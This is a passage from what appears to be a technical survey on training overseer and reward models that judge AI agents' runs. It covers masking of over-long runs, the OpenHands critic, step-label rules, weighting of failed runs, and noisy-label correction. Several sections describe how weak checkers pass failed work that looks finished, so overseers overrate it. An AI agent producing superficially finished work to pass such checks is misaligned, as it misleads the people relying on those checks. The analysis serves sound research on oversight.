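- *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks over-long runs so that the agent isn't discouraged from exploring at length.
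- *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) masks them too, but still includes their rewards in the average against which it compares other attempts at the same task. A masked run can therefore still influence training.

Gupta and Joshi cite work in which masking helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long, possibly because a short limit cuts off more runs that were going well.

These experiments all trained agents, so they are only indirect evidence about overseers. Some runs reach the limit because the agent is going in circles, and an overseer may not learn to recognise this behaviour if those runs are masked during training. Where tests exist, it seems better to run them on the unfinished work and record the timeout separately. The overseer can then learn to judge whether the work is correct without using length as a proxy.

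Masking is easier to defend when the infrastructure fails. *SWE-Master* excludes runs whose container didn't start, since the agent had no part in that failure. But an agent can also break its own environment, for example by filling the disk with logs so that a later write fails. Discarding that run would hide the agent's mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore include separate features for external faults and agent-caused faults among their 24. Even external outages don't affect all runs equally, because a longer run has more time to encounter one.

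### The OpenHands critic

Wang, Chen and colleagues built their critic for OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, where most outcomes are missing. Of the 151,837 segments in their data from real use, only 4% have a survival label and 6% have a merge label, which records whether the project accepted the proposed change.

Segments without an outcome label were still used for training, with substitute labels that require no outcome. A language model read every segment and recorded 24 features. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as repeating a failed action, nine describe the user's reaction, and two describe infrastructure problems. The critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, learns to predict these features for every segment but learns to predict success only from segments with an outcome label, so it never treats a missing label as a failure.

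To test the critic on held-out segments from real use, the researchers measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). They also had the critic choose among eight attempts at each of 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Critic trained on | AUC in real use | Success when choosing the best of eight |
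|---|---|---|
| No critic, random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 for merging, 0.45 for survival | 45.6% |
| Merge labels | 0.64 for merging | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 for merging | 72.1% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 for survival | 63.6% |
| Survival labels and features | 0.69 for survival | 73.8% |

In real use, the critic trained only on benchmark data was useless, and OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes from this that a critic needs data from real use. But the benchmark-only critic was trained on just 4,238 runs, so the comparison with the full critic changes the amount of data as well as its source.

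The benchmark-only critic also did worse than random choice on SWE-bench itself, even though its AUC there was 0.59. AUC compares runs from different tasks, so a critic can score well by recognising easy tasks and still rank the attempts at any one task badly. Half the attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half from Claude Opus 4.5, and the critic chose 3.9 points better than chance among Sonnet's attempts but 8.8 points worse among Opus's.

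The 24 features clearly improved selection on SWE-bench, by 10 points with survival labels and 15 with merge labels. Their value in real use is much less certain, since adding them raised the AUC for survival by 0.04 but lowered the AUC for merging by 0.06. Most of the features are also only weakly related to real outcomes. On SWE-bench, runs with an incomplete implementation succeeded 21 points less often than others, and runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed action succeeded 20 points less often. In real use, these runs succeeded 1 and 6 points more often than others, respectively. The strongest sign of failure in real use was a user asking the agent to remove or undo its work, which was associated with a 13-point lower success rate.

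Missing labels may explain part of this. A segment has an outcome label only if the work produced a proposed change that the researchers could trace. If an agent kept repeating itself and the user gave up, the segment probably has no label. The labelled segments with repetition would then mostly be ones where the agent eventually recovered, so repetition would look harmless.

### Is code survival a better label than merging?

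OpenHands calls code survival a stronger training signal than merging because the critic trained on survival has an AUC of 0.69, against 0.58 for the one trained on merging. But each critic was tested on its own target, survival on 1,083 segments and merging on 1,547, so the difference doesn't show which signal is better for training. Survival may be easier to predict from a record of the agent's work, since a merge also depends on things like whether a reviewer had time.

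The gap also appears only when the critics train on the features. Without the features, the figures are 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried three versions of the survival critic and one of the merge critic. Counting a segment as a success only if all of its code survived gave the AUC of 0.69. Counting it as a success if at least half survived gave 0.54, and predicting the exact share that survived gave 0.51, both lower than the merge critic's 0.58. The best version ignored partial success, which undermines one of their explanations for why survival labels do better, namely that they give credit for it.

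The two critics can be compared on SWE-bench, although success there isn't what matters to OpenHands' users. With the features, the survival critic scores 73.8% and the merge critic 72.1% when choosing the best of eight, a difference of two or three tasks, while the merge critic has a slightly higher AUC (0.64 against 0.62). Without the features, the survival critic scores 63.6% and the merge critic 57.1%, a difference of about ten tasks, which is some evidence in favour of the survival critic.

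Regardless of these scores, survival has the advantage of being measured for each segment, whereas all the segments behind a change share one merge label. To find out whether this produces a better critic, the researchers could test both critics on segments that have both labels, scoring each critic on both targets. If the survival critic also predicted merging better than the merge critic did, the case for survival would be strong.

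## Step labels built from outcomes and the weighting of failed episodes

When a project accepts a change, every segment of work behind it gets the same "merged" label. Developers who train process reward models have to derive even more labels from each outcome, because a run with a single result may have a hundred steps. They use several rules to do this, which often give the same step different labels, partly because the rules are designed to estimate different things. Each rule also relies on an assumption that agents can violate.

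In the failed run used earlier to illustrate prefix value, the chance of success starts at 0.60 and ends at 0, with the largest fall at step 2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success after the step | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Every step inherits the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps before the first error are good | Good | Bad | No label | No label | No label |
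| Blame shrinks by 10% per step back from the failure | −0.66 | −0.73 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Good if any of eight restarts succeeds: chance of a "good" label | Over 99% | 90% | 94% | 34% | 0% |
| Mix of the outcome and the overseer's own predictions (temporal difference) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |

The first-error row assumes a judge that correctly picks step 2, and the last row assumes an overseer whose current predictions match the true chances. Another rule treats a run as being as bad as its worst step. It gives the steps no labels, so the overseer has to infer which step is at fault.

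### Copying the outcome onto the steps

Copied outcomes are poor labels of soundness but valid, though very noisy, evidence about prefix value. If many runs passed through the same history, the average of their copied outcomes would approach the true chance of success, and a standard loss trains the overseer to predict that average. Copying outcomes therefore relies on the training data containing enough similar situations for the noise to cancel. A hundred-step run gives a hundred labels but only one independent result, so a single error by the checker makes all hundred labels wrong.

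Choudhury explicitly groups runs that share the same history and action, then averages their outcomes. This suits his text game, where agents choose among short commands and a game lasts at most 30 steps. In a software task, two runs rarely have identical histories after the first few steps, so most groups would contain one run and the average would just be that run's outcome.

His formula also allows discounting, which gives a step a smaller share of the reward the further it is from the end. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, discounting changes only the labels in successful runs, because every step of a failed run still gets 0. To discount blame as well, a developer has to score failure as −1. Discounting blame assumes that later steps are more responsible for the failure, which is doubtful for agents because problems often appear long after their cause. With a discount of 0.95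 per step, an action 17 steps before the end (the median delay in Hu and colleagues' desktop runs) gets only 42% as much blame as the last action.

Discounting also makes the label depend on length. With the same discount, the first step of a ten-step success gets 0.63 and the first step of a 50-step success gets 0.08, regardless of how good either step was. A developer who wants quick solutions may accept this, but the label is no longer a probability of success.

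### Good until the first error

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, trained an agent to operate unfamiliar desktop software using its own runs. A judge called the World State Model reads the screenshots from a run and reports whether it succeeded, where any redundant steps begin and, if it failed, which step was the first error. The rule then works as follows:

- In a success with no redundant steps, every step is good.
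- In a success with redundant steps from step k onwards, the steps before k are good.
- In a failure whose first error is step e, the steps before e are good and step e is bad.

Steps after the first error get no label. This avoids having to decide whether a careful test of the wrong file is good or bad, but it discards any steps the agent took to recover.

The rule assumes that the judge can find the first error. Sun and colleagues trained the World State Model on 860 runs annotated by GPT-4o, keeping an annotation only if its verdict on the whole run agreed with the benchmark's checker. That filter doesn't test whether the annotation put the error at the right step. If the judge marks an error too late, the true mistake and the steps that followed from it get "good" labels. In Shen and colleagues' restart experiment, the judges placed their marks after the decisive drop more often than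 before it.

Wrong verdicts on whole runs also produce wrong step labels. On office and professional software, 69.3% of the World State Model's success verdicts were right. In the other 31%, the rule labels the steps of a failed run as good, at least up to the first redundant one. When Sun and colleagues rewarded the agent for steps labeled good, its success rate on tasks in the code editor VS Code still rose from 13.0% to 34.8%. When they used a larger judge without special training, whose success verdicts were right much less often, the agent ended up at 11.6%.

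### One success in eight restarts

A restart rule labels steps by experiment instead of using a judge. The developer returns to a point in the run, lets a model continue from there several times and counts the successes. Xi and colleagues describe the common version, which labels a step good if any continuation succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "hard estimation", as opposed to "soft estimation", which records the share of continuations that succeed.

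The hard rule is biased towards "good". If each continuation independently succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of a "good" label = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a step that leaves a 10% chance of success, eight restarts give 1 − 0.9^8 = 0.57.

| True chance of success after the step | One restart | Eight restarts | Sixteen restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 15% |
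| 5% | 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

More restarts strengthen the bias, although they normally make a measurement more accurate. With enough of them, the rule labels every step good unless success has become impossible. A blunder that cut the chance of success from 60% to 10% would go undetected 57% of the time, because the steps on both sides of it would be labelled good. The soft label avoids this bias because its average equals p for any number of restarts.

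*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset built with the hard rule. It contains 565,096 written solutions to questions about images, with 16 restarts per step. On average, 14% of restarts failed, yet the rule labelled only 3.57% of the 3.17 million steps as wrong. Li and colleagues argue that "good" labels based on very few successful restarts act like flipped labels. To test this, they compared two subsets, each a quarter of the data, with similar shares of wrong steps (12.6% and 11.0%). On average, 60% of restarts had succeeded in the first subset and 72% in the second, and training on the second gave the better reward model. The subsets probably differed in difficulty as well, so the comparison supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

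Restarts can also label a wrong step as correct when the continuing model repairs the mistake. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from eight restarts with human labels of steps in mathematical solutions. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model did the restarts. Using a larger model didn't reliably help, since stronger models are also better at recovering from errors.

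### Why irreversible actions rule restarts out

In mathematics, the written solution is the entire state, so a model can resume from any line as often as needed. But part of an agent's state is outside the record. To find out whether sending an email was a mistake, a developer would have to compare continuations from before and after it was sent, but nobody can unsend it. Each continuation from before that point might also email the same customer again. Payments, deletions without a backup, and messages that lead a colleague to act raise the same problem.

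A simulated copy of the environment avoids the harm if the developer prepared one in advance and it responds as the real one would. Even this can be hard, since about a quarter of Shen and colleagues' software runs didn't replay exactly. Restart labels are therefore available mainly for environments that a developer can reset, and an overseer trained only on them would have few examples of the actions where mistakes do the most harm.

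The other rules need only the recorded run, but they don't fully avoid the problem. For example, a rule can copy the outcome to the step that sent the email, but that label doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had waited.

### Repairing restart labels in mathematics

Two attempts to clean up restart labels report large gains, but both tested their methods only on mathematics.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first examined where the labels go wrong. A restart label places the first error too early if the continuing model fails from a sound step, which happens mostly on questions the model can rarely solve. It places the error too late if the model repairs the mistake and still gets the right answer. Most late labels were only a few steps off.

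The method therefore starts with questions that the model usually solves. For failed solutions to these questions, it uses soft labels for the two steps just before the first step from which every restart failed. To adjust for the ability of the model that continues the solution, it divides the success rate from a step by that model's success rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. A strong model that succeeds 45% of the time from a step and 90% from the beginning gives a label of 0.5, as does a weaker model with rates of 20% and 40%. The label is the prefix's value as a share of the initial chance of success. The correction assumes that a weaker model's chances are lower by the same proportion at every step.

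Ding and colleagues tested their reward models on ProcessBench, which scores how well a model finds the first error in a solution or recognises that there is none. Their best model scored 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels and 28.9 for one trained on ordinary restart labels from a different dataset. They also report a gain of 39.2 points over a model that scored 19.9, but they only prompted that model to act as a judge. Most of the gain could come from training a reward model at all, so it doesn't measure the value of the cleaning.

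Despite its score, the best model from Ding and colleagues reported errors in 52% of flawless solutions to olympiad problems, compared with 13% for the model trained on human labels. An overseer with that many false alarms would be of little use for deciding which runs people should review. Jia and colleagues later trained a reward model with the same method and got 29.1 on ProcessBench, hardly better than the 27.8 they got with ordinary restart labels. They used an existing public dataset, so the original gain may have depended on how Ding and colleagues chose and generated their data.

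Xie and colleagues used a language model to read each successful restart and reject it as evidence if a later step explicitly corrected the one being tested. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. They then trained a reward model, replaced any label that differed from its prediction by more than a set amount, and repeated the process.

| Training labels | ProcessBench score | Accuracy when choosing the best of eight answers |
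|---|---|---|
| Any of eight restarts succeeds | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repaired mistakes filtered out | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Filtered, then revised using the model's own predictions | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The total gain of 27 points on ProcessBench is large. The result for choosing answers is much less impressive, because the most common of the eight answers was right 75.8% of the time. Choosing answers with the model trained on uncleaned labels did worse than generating a single answer (72.7%).

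The same filter may not benefit agents. Rejecting restarts that recovered makes sense if the labels are meant to show whether a step is sound. But an overseer meant to estimate the chance of success has to account for recovery, so the filter would make it too pessimistic.

### Labels that use the overseer's own predictions

Xi and colleagues avoid restarts by using *temporal-difference* estimates, a reinforcement learning method that trains each prediction partly on later predictions. If an agent opens the right product page, the overseer's estimate should rise at once, and that rise is evidence that the preceding search helped, even before the purchase succeeds or fails.

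Let q_t be the overseer's current prediction after step t, T the last step and Y the outcome. If later rewards count in full, their formula for the label of an earlier step simplifies to:

label_t = λ^(T−t) × Y + (1 − λ) × (q_t + λ q_(t+1) + … + λ^(T−t−1) q_(T−1))

The last step's label is the outcome, Y. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the outcome counts. At 1, every step is labeled with the outcome. Lower values give more weight to the overseer's predictions, which reduces the noise from any one outcome but carries the overseer's existing errors into the labels.

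Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. Their WebShop shopping tasks allow six steps, so the outcome makes up at least 77% of the first step's label. In the other two environments, which allow 20 steps, it makes up at least 38%. In a software run of 100 steps, it would make up less than 1%, and almost all the rest would come from the overseer's own predictions. Information about the outcome would then reach the first step's label only over many rounds of training. Xi and colleagues' results therefore come from settings where the labels are still fairly close to copied outcomes.

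The overseer, called AgentPRM, also learns from the difference between neighbouring labels, which is the "progress" that a step made. Xi and colleagues compared it with an outcome reward model and with a model whose step labels were copied outcomes. Each overseer guided a search that kept the eight most promising partial runs and tried eight next actions from each. These are the results for an agent with 3 billion parameters:

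| Overseer | WebShop (100 tasks) | BabyAI (90 tasks) | TextCraft (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Copied outcomes | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Results are success rates on WebShop and TextCraft, a crafting game, and average reward on BabyAI, a grid world. The gain over copied outcomes is large on WebShop and negligible on BabyAI. The outcome model learned from complete runs but had to score partial ones, which put it at a disadvantage. With a smaller agent, the outcome model's WebShop success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened, probably because a wider search produces more partial runs that the model scores too highly.

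AgentPRM also did better than an overseer trained on restart labels, even though producing those labels took 1.9 times as many generated tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. On WebShop, AgentPRM scored 76.0 and the restart-label overseer 70.5 with the widest search. The gap narrowed to 74.0 against 72.0 when the overseers chose among 64 finished runs. The restart labels followed the "any of 16" rule, so they had the bias described above. Soft restart labels might have closed the gap, but Xi and colleagues don't report testing them.

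### A run is as bad as its worst step

In *multiple-instance learning*, a developer has labels only for groups of items and assumes that a group is bad exactly when at least one item in it is bad. Jia and colleagues apply this to mathematical solutions. Their overseer estimates the probability that each partial solution contains an error. During training, they use a formula to combine these estimates into one for the whole solution and compare the result with the known outcome.

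Taking the maximum of the estimated error probabilities failed because the last partial solution is the entire solution. The overseer could predict the outcome from that point alone and output a meaningless constant everywhere else, which made it an outcome reward model. Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted average in which the weight at point t is proportional to e^(p_t/α), where p_t is the estimated error probability, so points with higher estimates get more weight. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, a plain average gives 0.44. The weighted average gives 0.59 with α at 1 and 0.88 with α at 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.9.

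In the main experiments α was 1, so a point that is certainly wrong gets at most 2.7 times the weight of one that is certainly sound. This is closer to averaging than to finding the worst step. The method nevertheless scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for hard restart labels and 38.1 for the best competing method. Part of the small lead over that competing method may come from tuning, since Jia and colleagues chose α using one of the benchmark's four parts.

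The method assumes that a run fails exactly when it contains a bad step, which fits a chain of deductions much better than an agent's run. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 37% of agent runs break this assumption because they either succeeded despite a mistake or failed without one. Training on these successful runs would teach the overseer that the mistakes were sound, and training on these failed runs would push it to find a fault where annotators saw none. Jia and colleagues suggest that their approach extends to reasoning that backtracks, but their experiments don't include agents.

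### What a weight on failures does to the score

Most of these labeling rules are less reliable for failed runs, which mix correct and incorrect steps, so developers may want to give those runs less weight. A short calculation gives the effect of this weighting on an overseer's scores.

Suppose runs with a certain record succeed with probability p. Each success has weight 1 in training and each failure has weight w. If the overseer gives these runs a score of q, its expected loss under the usual log loss is:

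−p log q − w(1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires p/q = w(1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives:

q = p / (p + w(1 − p))

If runs succeed with probability p = 0.4 and failed runs have weight w = 0.5, the overseer learns a score of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.57. Squared error leads to the same formula, and randomly discarding half the failures has the same effect on average as setting w to 0.5.

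The weight multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 1/w. A constant weight therefore raises every score without changing their order, so it doesn't affect an overseer that only picks the best attempt. However, the scores no longer match actual success rates. With w at 0.5, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts any run with more than a one-in-three chance of success. A developer who knows w can convert a score q back to the original probability by computing wq/(wq + 1 − q).

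Shum and colleagues ran a closely equivalent experiment while developing SWE-RM. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed runs. They then tested each reward model on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of the test tasks in a single attempt, and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0%. Calibration error is the average gap between score and success rate, and AUC again measures ranking.

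| Successes to failures | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | Best of 32: Flash | Best of 32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

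The results largely match the formula. Ranking hardly changes with the ratio, while calibration error varies more than fourfold. A model trained on one success for every eight failures should give an average score of about 11%, 56 percentage points below Max's success rate. The measured error was 54 points. Shum and colleagues chose the 2:1 ratio as the best overall. Its advantage in calibration may partly reflect the strength of the agents, since Max succeeds almost exactly twice for every failure. For an agent that usually fails, the same ratio would make the scores much too high.

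Calibration matters most when the score serves as a reward, because training then depends on the distance between scores as well as their order. Shum and colleagues trained one agent on SWE-RM's score alone and another with a reward model that was about as good at picking the best attempt but had worse calibration and AUC. The first agent solved 33.0% of tasks in a multilingual benchmark, and the second solved 21.0%. Because the reward models also differed in AUC, the result doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

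### Weights that change the ranking

If the weight of a failed run depends on something the overseer can see in the record, the weighting distorts scores differently for each kind of run. Suppose a developer halves the weight of long failures because many of them hit a step limit. A short run with a 50% chance of success still scores 0.50, but a long run with a 40% chance scores 0.57 and ranks above it.

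Weighting failed episodes by progress is especially risky. A developer might give a failure that passed nine of ten tests a quarter of the usual weight because it was nearly right. Runs that look like near misses and succeed 45% of the time would then score 0.77, higher than runs that succeed 70% of the time and whose failures keep their full weight. The overseer would overrate almost-correct work, the kind of failure that people also find hardest to spot.

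A weight that depends only on the task is safer for choosing among attempts at that task, since they all get the same weight and keep their ranking. It still distorts comparisons between tasks, so it can affect which runs a developer selects for training or review.

### When failures should count for less

Lower weights are easiest to justify when the developer has specific evidence that certain failure labels are unreliable. If a task's tests reject valid solutions, a failure is weak evidence that the solution was wrong. But if the developer gives those failures a weight of 0 and keeps the successes, the overseer learns that every attempt at the task succeeds. If the tests reject nearly all correct work, dropping the whole task is better.

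A constant weight on failed runs can't exactly correct for false negatives when success rates vary. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 20% of successful runs and never passes a failed one. For runs with a true success rate of 40%, the weight that restores the right score is 0.71. For runs with a success rate of 90%, it is 0.29, because a much larger share of their failure labels are wrong.

Whether to give step labels from failed runs less weight depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If each step is labeled with its run's outcome as a proxy for whether the step was sound, the labels are less accurate in failed runs than in successful ones, because a failed run may contain many sound steps. A developer can then reduce the weight of the step labels in failed runs and keep the label for the whole run at full weight. If the labels are meant to estimate the chance of success, outcomes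 copied from failed runs are as valid as those copied from successful ones, and giving them less weight makes the overseer overestimate that chance.

Reducing the weight of failed episodes also reduces the weight of most examples of bad work. Few steps in the visual-reasoning data were labelled wrong, and Li and colleagues got better reward models from subsets with more wrong steps than from random subsets of the same size. Training on a tenth of the data, chosen to combine right and wrong steps with reliable "good" labels, worked as well as training on the full dataset. This suggests that selecting failures with clear labels is better than reducing the weight of all failures.

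Sun and colleagues tested a similar weight when training an agent. The weight controlled how strongly training pushed the agent away from actions labelled as errors. Success on VS Code tasks was 34.8% with a weight of 0, 37.7% with 0.2, and 23.1% with 0.8. The scores differ in steps of about 1.45 points, which suggests around 69 attempts per setting, so the gain from 0 to 0.2 is only about two attempts. The drop at 0.8 is much clearer. The best weight for an agent may not suit an overseer, though, because learning to avoid an action is different from learning to score it.

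### How recovery steps receive blame

Copying a failed run's label to every step especially penalises attempts to recover from errors. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) examines this in reinforcement learning for agents that call tools, mostly to run code while solving mathematics problems. The training method gives every part of a run the same credit or blame, based on the final answer. A tool call that worked correctly is therefore penalised if a later arithmetic mistake makes that answer wrong.

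Good calls in successful runs may not balance this out. Suppose five of eight attempts at a problem succeed, each with three turns and 40 tokens of tool calls per turn. The other three fail, each with five turns and 60 tokens of tool calls per turn. Both groups have 15 turns in total, so the method gives each token in a success +1 and each token in a failure −1. The tool calls in successful runs receive 15 × 40 = 600 units of credit, and those in failed runs receive 15 × 60 = 900 units of blame. The total is −300, so training discourages tool calls even though most attempts succeeded. The study proves that this total is negative whenever failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones.

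Retries make this worse. Agents were more likely to call a tool again after a call had failed, and in all four models tested, retries were more common in runs that ended with a wrong answer. Every retry in those runs received blame, even if it worked. Retries also lengthen a run, and a common way of averaging gives longer runs more weight. In 73.6% of training batches, this length weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative. During training, the agents kept using tools about as often, but a growing share of their calls failed.

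The remedy includes raising the credit of tool calls just enough that their average is never negative. Together with two other changes, this increased a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2%. Without the credit adjustment, accuracy was 30.3%.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* doesn't train overseers, but an overseer trained on outcomes copied to each step would learn from the same labels. Suppose a tool call fails in 100 runs. The agent retries in 60 of them and succeeds in 18, or 30%. In the other 40 it gives up on the tool and succeeds in 4, or 10%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, retrying tripled the chance of success, yet 70% of the retry steps are labeled as failures. An overseer that takes the earlier failure into account can still learn that retrying is better, because it compares 30% with 10%. One that ignores the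 earlier failure would compare the retries with runs in which nothing went wrong, and would learn to treat retrying as a bad sign.

Labels based on the change in prefix value handle this case better. After the failed call, the average chance of success across all 100 runs is 22%. A retry raises it to 30%, so the retry gets a positive label even if the run later fails.

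## Which label errors an overseer learns

An overseer can learn to score retries low because the misleading labels follow a pattern, with most retries labeled as failures. If the same number of misleading labels fell on random steps, training would be noisier, but the overseer would have no pattern to learn from them.

With a standard loss and enough data, an overseer's score for a run approaches the fraction of success labels among the runs the overseer cannot distinguish from it. Labelling errors do lasting harm to the extent that they change this fraction.

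### Errors that depend only on the true outcome

Let x be the record of a run and p(x) the probability that a run with this record truly succeeded. Let a be the checker's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate, and suppose that both are the same for every run. A run can then get a success label in two ways. Either it succeeded and the checker recognised this, or it failed and the checker passed it anyway:

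Pr(success label | x) = p(x) × (1 − b) + (1 − p(x)) × a

= a + (1 − a − b) × p(x)

= a + J × p(x)

For the running example, with a false-positive rate of 15%, a false-negative rate of 10% and a J of 0.75, the overseer learns these scores:

| True chance of success | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score learned | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The score rises with the true chance of success whenever J is positive, so the overseer ranks runs correctly even though 20% of its success labels were wrong. If J is 0, every run gets the same score, and if J is negative, the order reverses.

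The overseer's scores no longer match the true chance that a run succeeded. A developer who wants only runs with at least a 90% chance of success needs a cut-off of 0.825, and a cut-off of 0.95 would reject every run. The shift also depends on the kind of error the checker makes. All three checkers compared earlier had 87% accuracy, but a cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a different true chance of success for each: 47% for the checker in the example, 36% for the one that makes only false positives, and 74% for the one that makes only false negatives. It corresponds to a true chance of 50% only if the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

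Random errors also slow learning, because they shrink the differences the overseer has to detect. Suppose one kind of run succeeds 40% of the time and another 60%, but the checker marks 45% and 60% of them as successes. Telling the two kinds apart with the same confidence then takes about 1.8 times as many labelled runs as it would with error-free labels. If both error rates are 35%, J is 0.3 and it takes more than 11 times as many.

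Li and colleagues, who studied the visual-reasoning dataset with restart labels, worked out what random flips do to each training update. For an ideal model, the average squared size of the update from one example is proportional to p(1 − p) with clean labels. If a label flips with probability η, this becomes:

(1 − 4η) × p(1 − p) + η

With η at 10%, the value stays the same for a step that has an even chance of being right, but rises from about 0.01 to 0.11 for a step that is 99% certain to be right. Random errors therefore add the most disturbance on examples that should be easy. Li and colleagues use this to explain why a reward model trained on a random quarter of the data, for as many steps as on the full set, was only moderately worse. In their view, noisy updates limited the model more than the amount of data did. However, near-duplicate examples would also produce this result, and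 Li and colleagues describe the dataset as highly redundant.

### Loss correction

A developer who knows a and b can undo the shift after training by computing (score − a) / J. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, build the adjustment into the loss instead. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss for a run if its label is "success" and ℓ₀ the loss if its label is "failure". The aim is to find replacement losses, m₁ and m₀, that on average equal the loss the run would have had with its true label. A true success gets a success label with probability 1 − b, and a true failure gets one with probability a, so the replacements have to satisfy two equations:

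(1 − b) × m₁ + b × m₀ = ℓ₁

a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀ = ℓ₀

Solving them gives:

m₁ = [(1 − a) × ℓ₁ − b × ℓ₀] / J

m₀ = [(1 − b) × ℓ₀ − a × ℓ₁] / J

For the checker in the example, m₁ is 1.13ℓ₁ − 0.13ℓ₀ and m₀ is 1.20ℓ₀ − 0.20ℓ₁. A true success gets m₁ 90% of the time and m₀ 10% of the time, so the ℓ₀ terms cancel on average and the expected loss is ℓ₁.

Under log loss, the subtracted term ℓ₀ grows without limit as the score approaches 1, so a network that memorises a success label can push m₁ arbitrarily far below zero. This resembles the problem Kiryo and colleagues found when learning from confirmed successes alone. Dividing by J also magnifies every fluctuation when the labels are poor.

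Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this method "backward" correction, extend it to more than two classes and add a "forward" version that avoids the division. The forward version corrects the prediction instead of the loss:

1. The overseer outputs s, its estimate of the true chance of success.
2. The training program converts s into the chance of a success label, a + J × s. An s of 0.80 becomes 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75.
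3. It compares 0.75, not 0.80, with the label the checker gave.
4. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses s directly.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best-fitting s is the true chance of success. This guarantee is weaker than the backward correction's, which holds for every model, not just the best-fitting one. However, the forward correction did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and text.

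Both methods need a nonzero J and the two error rates, which must come from another source. They also assume that the rates are the same for every run. If they are, the uncorrected overseer already ranks runs correctly given enough data, so the main benefit of correction is scores that a developer can read as probabilities. Patrini and colleagues make a similar remark about highly flexible models, though they expect correction to help when data are limited.

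### When the error rate depends on the run

Real checkers break the assumption, because they pass some kinds of bad work much more often than others. If the rates depend on the record, the same derivation gives:

Pr(success label | x) = a(x) + [1 − a(x) − b(x)] × p(x)

Suppose that 100 of the 600 failures in the running example look finished, in that the agent's code runs and its summary is confident. The checker passes 80 of these and 10 (2%) of the other 500. The total is still 90 wrong passes, so the average false-positive rate remains 15% and J remains 0.75. Suppose also that the overseer can distinguish successes, failures that look finished, and other failures.

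| Kind of run | Runs | Success labels | True chance of success | Score learned | Score after correction with the average rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 400 | 360 | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Failures that look finished | 100 | 80 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Other failures | 500 | 10 | 0% | 0.02 | −0.17 |

The overseer learns that finished-looking failures succeed 80% of the time, and correction raises this to (0.80 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.87. The correction increases the worst error in the table because it assumes that only 15% of these failures passed. The impossible score of −0.17 is a warning that this assumption is wrong, but a developer who rounds negative scores up to zero will miss it.

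The errors also make the ranking worse. The three groups are still in the right order, but only because the other groups contain no uncertain runs. An ordinary run, for which the checker has a 2% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate, needs a true chance of success of at least 89% to score above a finished-looking run that certainly failed. If the checker passed more than 90% of the finished-looking failures, those failures would outrank the real successes.

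In principle, correcting with the right error rates for each kind of run would fix the scores. For finished-looking runs, a false-positive rate of 80% and a false-negative rate of 10% give a J of 1 − 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the overseer has learned a score of 0.80, the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.80) / 0.10 = 0, as it should be. But a learned score of 0.83 would be corrected to 0.30, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies any error by ten.

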